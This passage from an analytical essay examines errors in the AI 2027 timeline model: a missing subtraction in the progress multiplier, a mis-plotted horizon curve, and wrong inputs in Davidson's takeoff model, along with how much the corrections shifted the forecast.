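For the AI Futures Model, he also tried to keep the desired answer from influencing the input. He estimated how hard various doublings were relative to one another before he knew what rate of shrinking those estimates implied, then fitted the model's rule to them. The rule sped up too much at short horizons compared with long ones, but he kept it because he could not find a better one that was equally simple. At the median, each doubling takes 8% less effective compute than the one before, instead of 10% less time.

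He told AXRP that he now gives about 90% to the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth, up from 45% in the April model. His forecast still moved later because other parts of the model changed. A critic who disputes only the shrinking doubling times may therefore be disputing the part that the authors are least likely to give up.

Lifland also names evidence that would support his view. If AI is catching up with people at planning and correcting mistakes, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. In the interview he said this did not seem to be happening yet. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a stronger claim about large software tasks whose results are easy to check. It argues that progress on these is already well into the faster-than-exponential stage, because an AI system that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes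 can keep working almost indefinitely. It also says that poor judgement still holds AI back on many other tasks. A forecaster could accept all of this and still not know the right rate for a programmer's whole job.

### A missing subtraction

The coding error was in step 6. The model uses a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI's help than without it. Lifland's median inputs were about 1.1 for early 2025 and 8.5 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, and the program had to fill in the values between them. At the halfway point it used

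√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus one:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

In the published program, AI triples the pace of research at a point where the program's author thought AI would not quite double it. In both the published and intended versions, the speedup starts at 1.1, ends at 8.5 and rises smoothly in between, so the forecast did not look wrong.

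titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. Suppose the path to a superhuman coder is 60 months long. Thirty months before the start, in the autumn of 2022, the published rule gives a multiplier of 0.4. This would mean that AI was making researchers work at 40% of the speed they could have reached without it. Under the intended rule, the figure is 1.01. Nobody knows what the multiplier will be in 2028, but everyone knows that AI was not cutting the pace of research by more than half in 2022.

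Correcting this error alone moved the median nine months later. The version of the model with a steady doubling time had appeared to fit METR's earliest measurements fairly well, but only because the erroneous slowdown in research offset a doubling time that was too short for those years. After the correction, this version fitted the early data worse, and the version with shrinking doubling times fitted better. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the original good fit was partly luck, since nobody there had checked it before publication.

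A model can therefore pass a test against past data because of a bug. Testing the fit was still worthwhile, since it uncovered the multiplier of 0.4. But people who looked only at the time horizons, and not at the quantities the program used to calculate them, could have taken a fit caused by the error as support for the model.

### How far the corrections moved the forecast

Most of the total correction came from changes to assumptions instead of bugs. The table shows the effects on the median of the time-horizon method:

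| Correction | Change in months |
|---|---|
| Allowing better for diminishing returns to software research | +13 |
| Correcting the progress multiplier | +9 |
| Making shrinking doublings more likely at longer horizons | +5 |
| Adding uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 |
| Adding uncertainty about the rate of shrinking | +1 |
| Raising software's starting share of AI progress from 50% to 55% | −1 |

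Every change in the table except the multiplier correction comes from the May 2025 revision. Together, the changes in that revision moved the median by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. Their separate figures add up to slightly more because Lifland estimated each from 5,000 random runs, which leaves an error of a month or two. Correcting the multiplier as well moved the median to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

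Adding uncertainty about the rate of shrinking has surprisingly little effect, given how much the rate matters in the earlier table. The median changes little if the rate is about as likely to be too high as too low. Someone who is sure the rate is 1% would still get a very different forecast.

The AI Futures Project considers corrections of this size normal for a new field and points out that 30% is still a substantial probability. That is a fair reason to keep taking the possibility seriously, but it does less to defend the original number. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 and averaged this with the model's result. The published figure would have raised her forecast to about 38%, and the corrected one to 25%. She would have learned something about the modellers' assumptions from either figure, but most of her change of mind in April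 2025 would have come from mistakes.

She also had little chance of noticing the errors by intuition. Someone who multiplies ten probabilities of 90% and gets 350% knows at once that the answer is wrong. A median of August 2027 instead of May 2028 doesn't look wrong, particularly when the model's 80% range spans more than 13 years. The calculation is informative because people can't do it without a computer, but this also makes its errors hard to see. Publishing the code partly solves this problem. Johnson and titotal could find the faults because they could run the program with their own inputs, and the AI Futures Project paid each of them $500 for doing so. Intuitive forecasts can't be tested this way, although they also avoid coding errors such as a missing subtraction.

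A different bug affected the best-known graph from *AI 2027*, which showed the time horizon rising ever faster. The modellers had drawn this curve separately instead of taking it from the simulation. They meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the last, but the code applied the 15% reduction to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. With the horizon measured in seconds, going from eight seconds to about 4,660 hours takes 21 doublings of the horizon but only three of its logarithm. The faulty curve rose more quickly in 2025 than the intended one, but the two ended in a similar place at the start of 2027.

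When the results for OpenAI's next systems came out close to the faulty curve, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the final text of *AI 2027*, cited this as support for the forecast. The project found the bug only after titotal had published the critique. It argues that the mistake made its evidence look weaker, because the simulation's typical path was lower in 2025 and the new systems would have been further above it. That may be so, but the project agrees that the new results were only minor evidence at the time. They mainly showed that horizons were doubling quickly, and could not show that each doubling would take less time than the last.

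### Wrong inputs in Davidson's takeoff model

Wrong inputs can distort a forecast as much as wrong code. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, an earlier simulation of how AI could speed up its own development, inspired many of the choices in the April model. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that some of the key inputs to Davidson's model seem to have been far off, and that correcting them moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This is their assessment, not Davidson's, and they mention it only in passing. If they are right, the model computed correctly, but wrong inputs put its median about ten years later than the right ones would have.

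Errors in inputs are easier for outsiders to find, because a reader can dispute a number without understanding the program. Kokotajlo gives the example of a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whose median estimate of the computation needed to run transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude higher than for GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high, and was able to tell him so because Sanders had written the figure down. Once people agree on a better figure, they can also use the model to calculate how much the forecast date should move. In Davidson's case, it probably moved further than most people would have guessed.

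### Whether the calculation shaped the forecast

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, joined the argument over titotal's critique. He had followed many drafts of *AI 2027* but was not one of its authors and did not claim to speak for them. He doubted that the curve-fitting had much influence on the beliefs of almost anyone involved. He saw it more as a rough check that the scenario was not absurd, like a quick estimate in the middle of a blog post. He argued that people with a forecast this complicated have a mental model that accounts for far more than any formal one.

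After comparing recollections with Lifland, Kokotajlo replied that this was somewhat accurate but undersold the supplements. His own median had been 2027 when the project began in 2024, before METR published its trend. Lifland recalls the reasons for that median in his interview. AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long tasks, and companies had not yet trained them much on those. Kokotajlo also expected AI to max out every benchmark he knew of by about 2027. A crude early version of the second forecasting method also contributed. Later modelling helped move his median to 2028, but the authors kept the scenario's date because rewriting the scenario would have taken too long.

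Lifland likewise says that the timelines supplement mainly explained the authors' reasoning, but that working on the simple forecast shortened his own timelines. So Habryka seems largely right about where the scenario's date came from, but seems to overstate his case about what the forecasters believed.

To the extent that he is right, the bugs barely affected the authors' beliefs, and a correct calculation would not have improved them much either. Readers who expected AI sooner because a simulation had produced August 2027 would then have been relying on the simulation much more than the authors did. They would have done better to ask how good Kokotajlo's judgement is, and whether a few more years of training on long tasks would be enough. One participant in the discussion reported that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not generated the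 story.

A rough check can still be useful, but only if it could have failed. Kokotajlo said that the authors would have rewritten the scenario if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. The model could hardly have led them to that conclusion, because in 45% of its runs each doubling took less time than the last, and those runs would have allowed an early date for almost any level of ability in 2025. A short starting horizon could have counted strongly against 2027 only in the other runs.
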